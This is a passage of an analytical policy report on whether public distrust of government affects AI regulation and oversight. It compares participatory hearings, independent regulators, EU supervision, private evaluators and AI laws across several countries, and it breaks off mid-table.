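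The OECD survey and the Pew and Ipsos polls did not cover Taiwan, so its current level of trust is hard to compare with other countries'. The 2014 protests support the idea that distrust can start a participatory process, but they can't explain why Taiwan was still using participatory methods ten years later under a different governing party.

### Brazil's AI bill

Brazilians have little trust in their Congress or in each other, so Brazil should be a good place to look for participation driven by distrust. Its lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, passed a first AI bill in 2021. The Senate thought it too lenient, according to *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023), and asked a commission of legal experts to draft a stricter one. The commission reported in December 2022, and its text became bill 2338 in May 2023.

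A Senate committee then held a long series of hearings, and the public could send in questions and comments online. In a Senado Federal transcript, one speaker claims that there had been hundreds of hearings and that the text changed at each stage. ITS Rio (2024), a Brazilian technology policy institute, complained that the process had participation but little diversity, and compared it unfavourably with the broad public consultations behind Brazil's earlier laws on internet rights and data protection.

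Organised interests had other ways to influence the bill. The news site Brasil de Fato reported that lobbying by technology companies and the national industry confederation, along with resistance from the right, had prevented a committee vote. The parties eventually reached a deal that removed social media algorithms from the list of high-risk systems. The Senate passed the bill, which had received almost 200 amendments, on 10 December 2024. This bargaining makes it very hard to tell which changes came from public comments.

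The Chamber started its own hearings in May 2025. *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025) classifies the outside speakers at the hearings held through September.

| Sector | Share of speakers |
|---|---|
| Private sector | 33.1% |
| Government | 27.7% |
| Civil society | 21.6% |
| Technical and scientific community | 15.0% |

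No civil society groups spoke at the hearing on national competitiveness or at the two on infrastructure, although these covered public funding and regulatory trials as well as hardware. The figure for civil society's share may also be too high, because Rodrigues and colleagues did not check whether the groups in that category were independent of business. Participants in the hearings did raise topics that the Senate had not examined in depth, such as shared computing facilities and committees on digital bioethics.

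None of this has produced a law. In June 2026, the Chamber's president ruled out an immediate vote because the rapporteur was still writing his report and the two houses had to agree (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, 2026). According to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026), Congress postponed the vote in July until after the October elections, and the bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November.

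Brazil's process was open and, unlike Belgium's, concerned a real bill. But participants weren't chosen by lot, and the people with the time and money to follow a bill for three years were mostly professionals. If distrust of politicians creates demand for ordinary citizens to decide, such hearings don't satisfy it.

### Whether participation raises trust

Governments often consult people in the hope of earning their trust. The OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) reports that only 31% of people in its member countries feel that the political system lets people like them have a say in what the government does. Among those who feel they have a say, 69% trust the national government, compared with 22% of those who don't. This 47-point gap is one of the largest in the survey, and in Brazil it is 53 points.

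These figures don't show that giving people a say would raise trust by anything like 47 points. One reason is that people who voted for the governing party are more likely both to feel heard (38%, against 25% of others) and to trust the government (54%, against 28%). Party loyalty could therefore produce a link between the two even if feeling heard had no effect on trust.

A rough calculation shows how large that link would be. Take 100 government voters and 100 other people. Of the 63 who feel heard, 38 are government voters, or 60%. Of the 137 who don't, 62 are government voters, or 45%. If trust depended only on party, it would be:

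Feel heard: 0.60 × 54 + 0.40 × 28 ≈ 44%

Don't feel heard: 0.45 × 54 + 0.55 × 28 ≈ 40%

Party loyalty alone would thus produce a gap of about 4 points, so most of the 47-point gap must come from something else, probably the effect of trust on whether people feel heard. People who already think well of the government tend to assume that it listens, whether or not they have ever sent it a comment.

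The link looks much smaller when the OECD uses a regression to account for other differences between people. Believing that the government would adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation goes with 2.0 points more trust in the national government. Feeling that one has political influence more generally goes with 3.2 to 3.4 points more trust in the national government and parliament. The OECD suggests that trust might rise if AI tools made participation feel more influential. That is possible, but the regression compares different people at one moment, so trusting people may simply be more optimistic about consultations.

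A better test would compare the volunteers Taiwan's ministry picked by lottery with those it turned away for lack of places. The ministry could have asked both groups how much they trusted the government, before the event and a year later. Even a clear result would apply only to the participants, but an oversight regime needs the trust of millions of people who will never sit on a panel and may not know that one took place.

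Participation can also deepen distrust. Only 32% of people in OECD countries expect their government to adopt proposals from a public consultation. A sceptic who sends a ministry a careful comment on hiring software and gets no answer may take the silence as proof that the consultation was a sham, a reason for distrust they wouldn't have had if the ministry had never asked. Aaronson and Moreno argue that the Australian, Colombian and American consultations were unlikely to build trust for this reason, although they studied how officials behaved and did not measure trust.

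The best-known example comes from climate policy. In 2019, President Emmanuel Macron convened 150 French citizens, chosen by lot, to propose ways to cut emissions, and promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". The government later weakened or dropped many of them. At their last meeting, in February 2021, the members gave the government's response an average score of 3.3 out of 10.

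## Whether distrust leads to delegation

A distrusted government can hand AI oversight to a body the public might trust more, such as an independent agency, the European Union or a private auditor. Political scientists have good explanations for why governments give up power, but these mostly concern investors and rival parties rather than public distrust. And in Spain and Italy, where most people distrust the national government, AI supervision has stayed close to ministers.

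### Why a government would tie its own hands

Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, reviews the usual explanations for delegation: specialists know more than ministers, legislators save the time they would spend agreeing on details, and somebody else takes the blame for failures. Majone doesn't think these explain why European governments, which rarely delegated in the past, now do so often. Majone thinks the main reason is that governments need to make credible commitments, meaning promises that people believe a government will keep even when it would rather not.

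Elected governments struggle to make such promises because they can't bind their successors, or even themselves. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi, 2005) gives an example from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. A government announces that it won't build flood defences for houses on a flood plain. People who don't believe it build there anyway, and once the houses are built, the government would rather protect them than let them flood.

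Hiring software could raise the same problem. Suppose it costs a software maker €2 million to make a tool fair enough to pass an audit, and the fine for failing is €5 million. If *p* is the chance that the authorities will really impose the fine, fixing the tool is cheaper when:

5*p* > 2, or *p* > 0.4

A maker who expects ministers to intervene on its behalf (*p* = 0.3) won't fix the tool. If an agency that ministers can't influence raises *p* to 0.6, the maker fixes the tool and pays no fine. But if ministers already have a reputation for keeping their word (*p* = 0.8), the maker would fix the tool even without the agency. A distrusted government therefore has more to gain from delegation, provided it actually gives up control. *Same, But Different* (Gilardi, 2007) states that delegation adds credibility only if the government has no opportunity to influence the agency's decisions.

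To test the theory, Gilardi scored 106 regulators in 17 Western European countries on their formal independence, from 0 to 1. The score covers the rules on an agency's head, board, budget, staff and powers, and its relations with government and parliament. The average was 0.41. About a fifth of the regulators scored 0 because a ministry did the work itself.

Regulators of telecommunications and electricity scored about 0.32 higher than those of medicines, food safety and the environment, with finance and competition in between. This fits the theory, because a company that has built a power station can't move it if a new government forces prices down. AI supervision mainly protects people's safety and rights, so it is more like food safety regulation. Governments would then have less reason to make an AI regulator independent, though the complexity of AI might give them another reason. Elgie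 and McMenamin (2005) found that French authorities' independence depends on both the complexity of their field and the need for credible commitments in newly opened markets.

Distrust between parties also matters. A government that expects to lose power may create an independent agency so that its opponents can't easily undo its policies. Gilardi measured how often governments lose office to parties with different views. Gilardi's simplest model implies that regulators score about 0.25 higher in countries where such changes are fairly frequent than in the most stable countries. The score drops by about 0.06 where power changes hands even more often, perhaps because a party that will soon be back in office would mostly be restricting itself.

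None of these studies measured public trust. They offer reasons why a government might delegate when firms or rival parties distrust it, which could happen even if voters liked it. Gilardi also left open whether independent regulators make a government's promises more believable.

### Whether distrustful people want experts

Voters who believe independent experts can govern more effectively and responsibly than politicians could also push governments to delegate. *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts* (Bertsou and Caramani, 2020) measured these technocratic attitudes in nine European democracies, using questions about elites, expertise and dislike of politics. About 12% of people had a technocratic profile, and the share was higher in Southern and Eastern Europe, at 13% to 20%.

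Surveys that ask a single question produce much higher figures. An article from LSE (2016) reports that 83% of Poles and 84% of Romanians favoured having unelected experts make political decisions. The technocratic profile also requires wanting an elite to govern, and many of these people probably like the idea of expertise without wanting that.

People with technocratic profiles were dissatisfied with representative politics, but they trusted political institutions more than people with populist profiles did, and were better educated. People with populist profiles also strongly wanted more expertise in politics. Their support for expertise is better evidence that distrustful people might accept an expert regulator, although the questions weren't about AI.

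Eri Bertsou and Giulia Pastorella found in an earlier study that people who distrust representative institutions are more favourable to expert rule. Differences between countries were more closely related to a communist past than to corruption or wealth. The University of St.Gallen's *Technocratic attitudes in Europe and the US* (2025) reports that the structure of technocratic attitudes remained stable through the COVID-19 pandemic, when experts were unusually prominent.

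But people may distrust the experts too. An agency is still part of the state, and many people who understand AI models have worked for the companies that make them. Someone who thinks the labour inspectorate serves employers may expect a new AI agency to serve AI companies. The public trust that Maggetti and colleagues found in existing regulators may not extend to a new one for AI.

Delegation could even increase distrust if people feel that nobody they elected is in charge. In *Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, Voigt discusses the charge that bodies outside electoral control strengthen populists and contribute to democratic decline. Majone's answer to the legitimacy problem is to keep regulators independent but make them more accountable.

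### Supervision in Spain and Italy

The AI Act requires every EU country to have an authority that polices AI systems on its market and another that approves the organisations that assess them. Spain created an agency for AI, while Italy gave the work to two existing government agencies.

Spain created the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) in 2023, before the EU AI Act became law. Its statute, *Real Decreto 729/2023* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2023), provides for "technical independence", and people must challenge the agency's decisions in court, not before a minister. But AESIA belongs to the digital ministry, and the state secretary for digitalisation and AI, a political appointee, is automatically its president. The president chairs the governing council, has the casting vote and proposes candidates for director.

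The council consists mainly of officials. Its members are six ministry representatives, one AI expert and the director, according to the Spanish news site esmartcity.es (2025). The digital ministry alone has four seats (esmartcity.es, 2023). The first director, Ignasi Belda, was chosen from 106 applicants (esmartcity.es, 2024). After about a year and a half, Belda resigned in January 2026 (BOE, 2026). The council had already unanimously approved the president's nominee, Alberto Gago, as successor (BOE, 2026).

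It is hard to say how independent this makes AESIA, because either its director or its president could count as its head. Gilardi's index scores agencies partly on who appoints the head. AESIA scores 1 out of 1 if the head is the director, whom the council appoints, but 0.25 if it is the president, whom the cabinet appoints as state secretary. With the president as head, AESIA would also score 0 on whether the head may hold another government post, because the president must hold one. Ministers can clearly influence the agency, so it doesn't meet Gilardi's condition for making their promises more credible.

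Italy's Law 132 of September 2025 divides supervision between the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) and the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID). The table compares the two countries.

| | Spain | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises AI | AESIA, a new agency for AI | ACN and AgID, existing agencies for cybersecurity and digital government |
| Who appoints the head | The governing council, from candidates the state secretary proposes | The prime minister, or for AgID a minister acting for the prime minister |
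| Formal independence | Technical independence within the digital ministry | Both agencies answer to the prime minister or a delegated minister |
| Main powers | Inspections and fines | ACN inspects and fines; AgID approves the organisations that assess AI systems |
| Staff | A new workforce | Existing workforces, hired mainly for other tasks |

AESIA has had the power to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025, according to El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026). But building a new agency takes time. AESIA opened a competition for permanent staff in March 2025, and its *Relación de personas aspirantes propuestos para excluir del proceso selectivo* (2026) shows that the selection panel was still sorting applicants in February 2026. The agency's director signed another document on these posts, the *Resolución de la Dirección* (2026), that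 July. Italy's agencies could start with their existing staff, though a cybersecurity specialist doesn't necessarily know how to test hiring software for bias.

Neither arrangement gives one body sole control of AI supervision. In Spain, the labour inspectorate keeps its powers over working relationships, so it and AESIA could both investigate the same hiring tool. AESIA also has to promote AI and help the market grow, which might make it reluctant to punish a promising company. ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reports that a wider AI governance bill was before parliament in June 2026 and that the bill worried the data protection authority.

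Trust doesn't explain well whether governments give AI supervision to independent bodies. Spain and Italy have low trust, but neither did so. Italy had an obvious candidate in its data protection authority, the Garante, whose members parliament elects and which had already forced ChatGPT offline, but it chose agencies that answer to the government. Spain's stated reasons for creating AESIA, its AI supervision agency, were the coming EU law and the national recovery plan, not public distrust. High-trust Denmark also gave the leading role to an agency under its digital ministry.

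EU rules limit what these examples can show. The AI Act requires national authorities to work independently and impartially, and sets stricter requirements for those that supervise some uses of AI in policing, migration and the courts. Governments therefore had to give up some control whether or not their citizens trusted them.

### Whether people look to Brussels instead

People who distrust their national government might want the EU to oversee AI, which researchers call the compensation hypothesis. The rival congruence hypothesis is that trust carries over, so people who distrust their national government also distrust the EU. They may see both as run by the same sort of politicians, or they may know little about the EU and judge it by their own government.

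The 2025 Pew poll reported by Poushter and colleagues asked people about their trust in the EU and in their own country to regulate AI effectively. The EU figures below are approximate.

| Country | Trust own country | Trust the EU | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Italy | 37% | 40% | 3 points |
| Greece | 22% | 40% | 18 points |

Trust in the EU is about the same in Germany and the Netherlands, and lower in Greece and Italy. This fits congruence. If people fully compensated for distrust of their national government by trusting the EU, trust in the EU should be highest where trust in the national government is lowest.

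A Greek deciding who should check hiring software has to choose between the Greek government and the EU, so it doesn't matter that Germans trust the EU more than Greeks do. Greeks are almost twice as likely to trust the EU on AI as to trust their own country, while Germans are equally likely to trust either. Distrust of national institutions may therefore lead people to prefer EU oversight, even though overall trust in the EU is low.

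The percentages also limit how many people might be compensating. At least 18% of Greeks must trust the EU without trusting Greece, even if every Greek who trusts Greece also trusts the EU. In Germany, that group could be anywhere from 0% to 30% of adults. Pew's published figures don't show where the true numbers fall in these ranges.

Greece's result could also be a statistical effect. A country with an extremely low score on one question will usually score less badly on another, because extreme scores are partly due to chance. Italians also have little trust in their own country, but they trust the EU only slightly more.

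Differences within countries mostly support congruence. In Germany, 43% of supporters of the far-right Alternative for Germany trust the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of other Germans. In Poland, 61% of people with a favourable view of the EU trust it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. These gaps may reflect opposition to European integration more than distrust of institutions in general, since supporters of right-wing populist parties tend to trust the United States on AI more than other Europeans do.

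A wider comparison suggests that both hypotheses could be partly right. Jordi Muñoz, Mariano Torcal and Eduard Bonet studied trust in national parliaments and the European Parliament in 2011. They found congruence among individuals, since people who trusted one tended to trust the other. But they found compensation between countries, since living in a country with highly trusted national institutions reduced trust in the European Parliament. Their study wasn't about AI, and Pew's figures for Germany and Italy don't show the same pattern between countries.

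The survey by Lundgren and Tallberg gives little support, outside Europe, to the idea that people favor international rules to compensate for distrust in national regulation. People in India, where trust in national AI regulation is very high, preferred international rules to national ones. Americans trust their country much less to regulate AI but had no clear preference.

Public distrust also doesn't seem to explain the EU's powers over AI. Under the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models in every member state. Majone's explanation, that governments distrust each other, is better. A national regulator may go easy on local companies, so governments that want strict rules everywhere prefer a European body to enforce them. For example, Ireland handles most EU data protection cases against large American technology companies because their European headquarters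 are there, and other countries' authorities have complained about the results. A single office can also hire scarce specialists more easily than 27 national ones. However, the AI Office isn't an independent regulator, because it is part of the Commission, which promotes AI as well as regulating it.

### Private standards, assessors and evaluators

The AI Act also relies on private bodies. In 2023, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for the Act, including procedures for human oversight. The law presumes that a company following an officially recognised standard complies with the requirements that standard covers. The standards committees, whose members often work for technology companies, therefore help decide what the Act's general language requires in practice. The EU has regulated products this way since 1985, so distrust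 of governments is unlikely to be why the Act relies on private bodies.

Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that national authorities approve to assess products before sale. The AI Act requires them for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already needed an outside assessment, such as many medical devices. Makers of hiring tools assess their own products. Makers that need a notified body choose and pay it themselves, which gives the body a reason to be lenient to get more work.

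Some AI companies have gone further than the law requires by giving outside evaluators internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). These evaluators publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

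The companies are using the strategy Majone describes for governments. A developer benefits from saying its model is safe, so the claim is more believable when it is backed by an evaluator the developer can't silence. But the evaluators still depend on the company for access. Their work also has little direct legal effect, which makes it closer to self-regulation than to delegated oversight. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a partial exception. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and it often calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models.

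Both companies are American, and the United States had the lowest trust in government to regulate AI of any country in the Ipsos poll. Private evaluation might be filling a gap left by public distrust. But the companies may instead want to avoid stricter laws or reassure customers. People who slightly prefer governments to technology firms as rule-makers may also not have much trust in an evaluator inside a firm.

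### Overseers who are overseen

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, proposes designing AI oversight on the assumption that any overseer may fail. Laux calls this institutionalised distrust, drawing on work by the sociologist Piotr Sztompka. Liberal constitutions have traditionally built in suspicion of power, and Laux extends that tradition to AI. The criminologist John Braithwaite gave the example of a jury, which has twelve members instead of one partly because any single juror might be corrupt.

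Laux distinguishes people who influence a decision from people who check it afterwards. A recruiter who sees a software ranking of applicants before choosing whom to interview influences the decision, while an auditor who examines a year of rankings checks it. Either may lack the skill to notice a problem or have a reason to ignore it. For example, recruiters may be too busy to question the software, and auditors may want to keep their client.

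Laux recommends six principles, which could apply to hiring software as follows:

- **Justification:** the employer tests whether its recruiters really notice biased rankings.
- **Periodical mandates:** auditors rotate, so that none depends on one client.
- **Collective decisions:** several people approve the tool together.
- **Limited competence:** no single body holds all the powers, and other bodies can challenge it.
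- **Justiciability and accountability:** rejected applicants can complain and go to court.
- **Transparency:** the public can see how the checks work and what they find.

The AI Act already contains some of these checks. At least two people must confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, and companies can appeal against a notified body's decision. But Laux's proposal is about making institutions deserve trust, so it isn't evidence that countries with distrustful citizens choose such designs.

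Layers of checks can also be slow and can block good products. Suppose three bodies examine every hiring tool, one after another. Each takes four weeks, misses 40% of discriminatory tools and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. If their mistakes are unrelated:

Discriminatory tools that pass: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%

Sound tools that fail: 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 27%

A single check would let through 40% of the discriminatory tools, but it would reject only 10% of the sound ones and take four weeks instead of twelve. The benefit of extra checks also depends on their independence. If the third body copies the second's findings, 16% of discriminatory tools pass. The principles can also conflict. Rotating auditors makes them less dependent on a client but gives them less time to learn how the client's systems work.

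Responsibility becomes less clear as more people share it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier find that the Act unevenly divides responsibility for guarding against people's tendency to rely too much on AI between the companies that provide AI systems and those that use them. Suppose an applicant is rejected because a recruiter accepted a biased AI ranking. The employer may blame the software maker's instructions, while the maker blames the employer for not training the recruiter. An outside auditor could add that the tool met the official standard. The applicant could complain to several bodies but might struggle to establish which was at fault.

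## Trust and AI law compared across countries

If low trust leads to strict oversight, countries where fewer people trust the government to regulate AI should tend to have stricter AI laws. No published study appears to have tested this. In a rough comparison of eight jurisdictions, the prediction fits poorly with trust data from one survey and fairly well with data from another, and the result changes again if American state laws are counted. Legal tradition matches the strictness of the laws in these eight jurisdictions better than trust does.

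### What researchers have compared

The nearest published work, Sun and Chen's *Destined for Balance?* (2025), examines why some governments concentrate control over AI in central agencies while others share it with local governments, companies and universities. It compares Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Russia, Singapore and the United States. It considers income per person, capacity for AI research and the ethical risks of AI as possible causes, but not trust.

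The study used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which suits small numbers of cases. This method scores each country from 0 to 1 on how fully it belongs to a group such as "high-income countries", then identifies combinations of conditions that regularly occur with the outcome. Rich countries with strong research tended to share control, while those with weaker research tended to centralise it, as did some countries with weak research and high ethical risk.

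A country can control AI centrally without regulating it strictly, since a central ministry can issue voluntary guidance. The link between shared control and research capacity may also come partly from how Sun and Chen measure them. They judge shared control partly by how many open AI models and developer communities a country has, and research capacity partly by how many AI systems it has developed. A country with a large AI industry will tend to score high on both, whatever its government does.

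Other international comparisons explain attitudes to AI rather than AI laws. AEI's *WEIRD institutions and consumers perceptions of artificial intelligence in 31 countries* finds that people in countries with more developed democratic institutions view AI less favourably, much as Kiss and Rosa-García found in 47 countries. Public wariness might lead to strict laws, but neither study tests this.

Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* examines legislation only within the United States. It finds that AI policymaking is associated with Democratic control, healthy public finances and a relatively young population. California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Washington have all three. The Bennett School at Cambridge is studying how AI policies spread between countries and why some governments make firmer commitments than others.

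### Eight jurisdictions, ranked and scored

The comparison below is only illustrative. It ranks eight jurisdictions by the share of people who told Ipsos in 2025 that they trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, as reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The EU figure is an unweighted average of the ten member states Ipsos polled.

Each jurisdiction also gets a score for the duties its AI laws impose on private firms before they release or use a system. The score is 2 for broad duties that include an assessment before sale, 1 for lighter or narrower duties, and 0 for none. It excludes voluntary guidance, rules for government departments, general laws on privacy or discrimination, and safety rules for particular products such as medical devices and cars.

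These exclusions matter because governments use the same words for very different things. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) points out that "AI regulation" has described both the British approach, which had no legally binding requirements, and the EU's AI Act, which has fines.

| Jurisdiction | Trust government to regulate AI | Main AI rules for private firms, December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
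| United States | 31% | Voluntary pledges; no general federal law | 0 |
| Japan | 32% | AI Promotion Act, with no penalties for firms | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 39% | Existing regulators and laws; no general AI law | 0 |
| Canada | 40% | Existing laws; a proposed AI act failed in 2025 | 0 |
| South Korea | 46% | AI Basic Act, with duties for high-impact uses | 1 |
| European Union | 48% | AI Act, with bans and assessments before sale | 2 |
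| India | 65% | Voluntary guidelines; compulsory labels on AI-made media | 0 |
| Singapore | 81% | Voluntary frameworks | 0 |

South Korea scores 1 because its law imposes lighter duties than the EU's. Firms that use AI for hiring or lending must manage its risks, be able to explain its results and provide human oversight, but they only have to make an effort to assess its effects on people's rights beforehand. The largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which ends in January 2027.

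Zeros are also common outside these eight. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined the rules for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer, including the EU. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting). But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU had a binding duty for developers to evaluate their models. If hardly any country has strict rules, there are few differences in strictness for trust to explain.

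### Counting the pairs

Eight jurisdictions make 28 pairs. A pair fits the claim if the less trusting jurisdiction has the higher score. The EU and Singapore fit, for example, because Europeans are less trusting and have the stricter law. The United States and the EU contradict it, because Americans are less trusting but have no comparable federal law. The United Kingdom and Canada tie at 0, so their pair counts neither for nor against the claim.

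Only 4 pairs fit the claim, while 9 contradict it and 15 are tied.

The United States scores 0 because the table covers only federal law, but some state and city laws impose duties before release or use. Since 2023, New York City has forbidden employers to use automated hiring tools that haven't had an independent bias audit within the past year. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and report on each new model by the time they release it. If these laws raise the American score to 1, the count becomes 9 pairs that fit and 8 that contradict.

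The choice of survey matters even more. The table below shows both counts recalculated with the Pew poll reported by Poushter and colleagues, which did not cover Singapore. From least to most trusting, Pew's order is Japan, the United States, the EU, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and India.

| Survey | American laws counted | Pairs that fit | Pairs that contradict | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
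| Ipsos | Federal only | 4 | 9 | 15 |
| Ipsos | Federal, state and city | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| Pew | Federal only | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| Pew | Federal, state and city | 10 | 4 | 7 |

The results differ because Britons and Canadians trust their governments less than Europeans do in the Ipsos poll, but trust their countries more than Europeans do in Pew's. Singapore's absence from Pew's poll doesn't explain the difference, because removing Singapore from the first Ipsos count would make the result even worse for the claim, with 2 pairs that fit it and 9 that contradict it.

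### Why eight cases prove little

The first count goes against the claim, but this could easily be chance. All 13 of its untied pairs involve the EU or South Korea, the only two jurisdictions that score above 0. If trust were irrelevant, those two could equally well have held any two places in the ranking, which gives 8 × 7 = 56 possible arrangements. In 15 of these, 4 or fewer pairs would fit the claim, so a result at least this unfavourable would occur about 27% of the time.

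To be persuasive, a result in favour of the claim would have to be almost perfect. At least 12 of the 13 pairs fit in 3 of the 56 possible arrangements, which is just over the 5% usually used as the cut-off for treating a result as more than chance. To fall below 5%, all 13 pairs would have to fit, with the EU the least trusting of the eight and South Korea the second least.

A single debatable score can also change the count substantially. India requires labels on AI-generated media. If that is considered a duty before release, India could score a 1, and the first Ipsos count would then have 13 contradicting pairs instead of 9.

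Canada's score depended partly on luck. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have imposed duties on the makers of high-impact systems, lapsed in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament suspended. The next government chose not to revive the bill in its old form, and Parliament does not seem to have passed a replacement. If Trudeau's government had lasted another year, Canada might have scored 2 with the same level of trust.

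The trust figures also come after some of the laws they are supposed to explain. The EU and South Korea passed their laws in 2024, and Ipsos ran its poll in March and April 2025. People might trust their government more on AI because it had just passed a law, or less because they disliked the law.

### Low trust without strict rules

Japan fits the claim poorly in both polls. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on guidance, requests for information and publicity, as Prabhakar and colleagues describe. The government said it wanted to make Japan the world's most AI-friendly country.

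Low trust in Japan may not mean much active distrust. In the Pew poll, 41% of Japanese adults trusted their country to regulate AI, about a fifth weren't sure, and 39% had little or no trust, compared with 73% in Greece. People without a firm opinion are unlikely to put much pressure on politicians to pass a strict law.

A score of 0 may also understate the force of Japan's rules. Japanese ministries have long used "administrative guidance", informal requests that companies usually follow because they depend on the same ministries for permits and goodwill. A software company that ignored a request about its hiring tool would not pay a fine, but it might have trouble the next time it needed a ministry's help.

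The United States fits the claim less well, because its public has low trust but clearly wants more regulation. In a 2025 survey covering all 50 states, reported by Stanford HAI, 41% of respondents worried that federal AI regulation would not go far enough, while 27% worried that it would go too far. The first group was larger in every state.

Federal policy has gone the other way. On returning to office in January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful systems to share their safety tests with the government. According to eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026), Trump has since relied almost entirely on voluntary pledges and executive orders. Under an order from June 2026, developers can choose to let officials see their most capable models up to 30 days early. In September, the heads of major AI companies signed an accord promising independent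 audits, but it has no penalties for breaking it.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American emphasis on innovation and markets is the least consistent with public preferences, including those of Americans. They also found that, across their seven countries, people with high incomes, good educations and professional or managerial jobs cared less than others about putting safety ahead of innovation. This may help explain the mismatch, because if politicians listen mostly to such people, distrust among everyone else may have little effect on the law.

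Democratic states have been the most active in making AI policy, but their party's general support for regulation explains this better than distrust of the federal government does. The states appear to support the claim better than the federal government does, because Democrats in the Pew poll trusted the United States to regulate AI much less than Republicans did. However, Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in May 2024, and California's legislature passed a strict bill on advanced AI that August, though the governor vetoed it. The president was then a Democrat, so Democrats probably trusted the federal government more than they do now.

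The fifty US states would still make a better test than eight national governments if someone measured trust in each state. The states share a federal government and, except for Louisiana, a legal tradition, so fewer other differences could distort the comparison.

The United Kingdom resembles the United States in having low trust, public demand for regulation and no general AI law. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* describes a growing gap between the public and the government. The technology ministry is prioritising sandboxes, which let companies test new products with exemptions from some rules. The article argues that independent oversight is essential because the public has little trust in government and companies, but the government has not treated low trust as a reason to legislate.

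### High trust without strict rules

Switzerland, which has high trust and no general AI law, seems to fit the claim. In February 2025, its government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and to adapt existing laws sector by sector instead of copying the EU's AI Act. It planned to publish draft changes by the end of 2026.

According to Ipsos, 55% of people in both Switzerland and Spain trust their government to regulate AI. Yet Spain, as an EU member, is covered by the AI Act, one of the world's strictest AI laws, while Switzerland is outside the EU and has no equivalent. The Swiss government's stated goals were to encourage innovation, protect fundamental rights and increase public trust in AI. It did not argue that people trusted it enough to make a law unnecessary. Swiss companies that sell AI systems in the EU must follow the AI Act anyway, which reduces the need for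 a Swiss version.

Singapore, which combines very high trust with voluntary rules, also fits the claim. RSIS's *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025), based on a national online survey, found that people in Singapore widely supported regulating AI and trusted the government, local universities and the armed forces to oversee it. This suggests that trust in officials has not led Singaporeans to see regulation as unnecessary. High trust might still give the government more time to try voluntary rules first, because people expect it to step in if those rules fail. The survey can't show whether that is why Singapore has no binding law.

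India's trust score doesn't fully explain its AI policy. In March 2024, the government told large online platforms to get its permission before releasing untested AI models. Start-ups and investors objected, and the government dropped the requirement about two weeks later. Indians' trust in the government can hardly have changed in that time. In November 2025, official guidelines recommended relying mainly on existing laws.

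### South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea and Vietnam have both passed comprehensive AI laws, although one is a competitive democracy and the other a one-party state.

The South Korean parliament passed the AI Basic Act almost unanimously on 26 December 2024, three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol had tried to impose martial law. Legislators had been working on AI for years and had already combined 19 bills into one, so this crisis of trust probably didn't cause the law, even though the timing fits the claim.

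However, the crisis may have affected South Korea's ranking. Ipsos finished its poll on 4 April 2025, the day the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office. By that autumn, under a new president, most South Koreans surveyed by the OECD said they trusted their national government. A comparison based on the spring poll may therefore reflect a temporary loss of trust rather than a lasting national trait.

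Vietnam's legislature passed an AI law in December 2025 that took effect in March 2026. The law sorts AI systems by risk and requires high-risk ones to pass an assessment before use, so Vietnam would score 2. Neither Ipsos nor Pew polled Vietnam, but about nine in ten respondents there said in the 2020 World Values Survey that they had confidence in the government. Placing Vietnam above Singapore in the Ipsos ranking would add seven pairs that contradict the claim and none that fit it.

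It's hard to know how much weight to give those seven pairs. Vietnamese people may hesitate to criticise the government to an interviewer. Even if their trust is real, it may have little influence on lawmakers who don't face competitive elections. Public trust can shape law through public demand only if politicians have some reason to respond to the public.

The two laws are more alike than the two political systems. Both governments want to build up their AI industries, and both laws combine duties for companies with measures to promote AI. Both laws came after the EU's AI Act and, like it, reserve the heaviest duties for the riskiest uses. Industrial policy and the EU's example could explain these similarities even if trust played no role.

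### Rival explanations

When countries are compared, factors other than trust can hide a real effect of trust on AI law by pushing the law in the opposite direction. They can also create the appearance of an effect by making low-trust countries stricter for some other reason.

| Other cause | How it could hide an effect of trust | How it could mimic an effect of trust |
|---|---|---|
| EU membership | Trusting and distrustful members have the same law | A low-trust member has a strict law that was made in Brussels |
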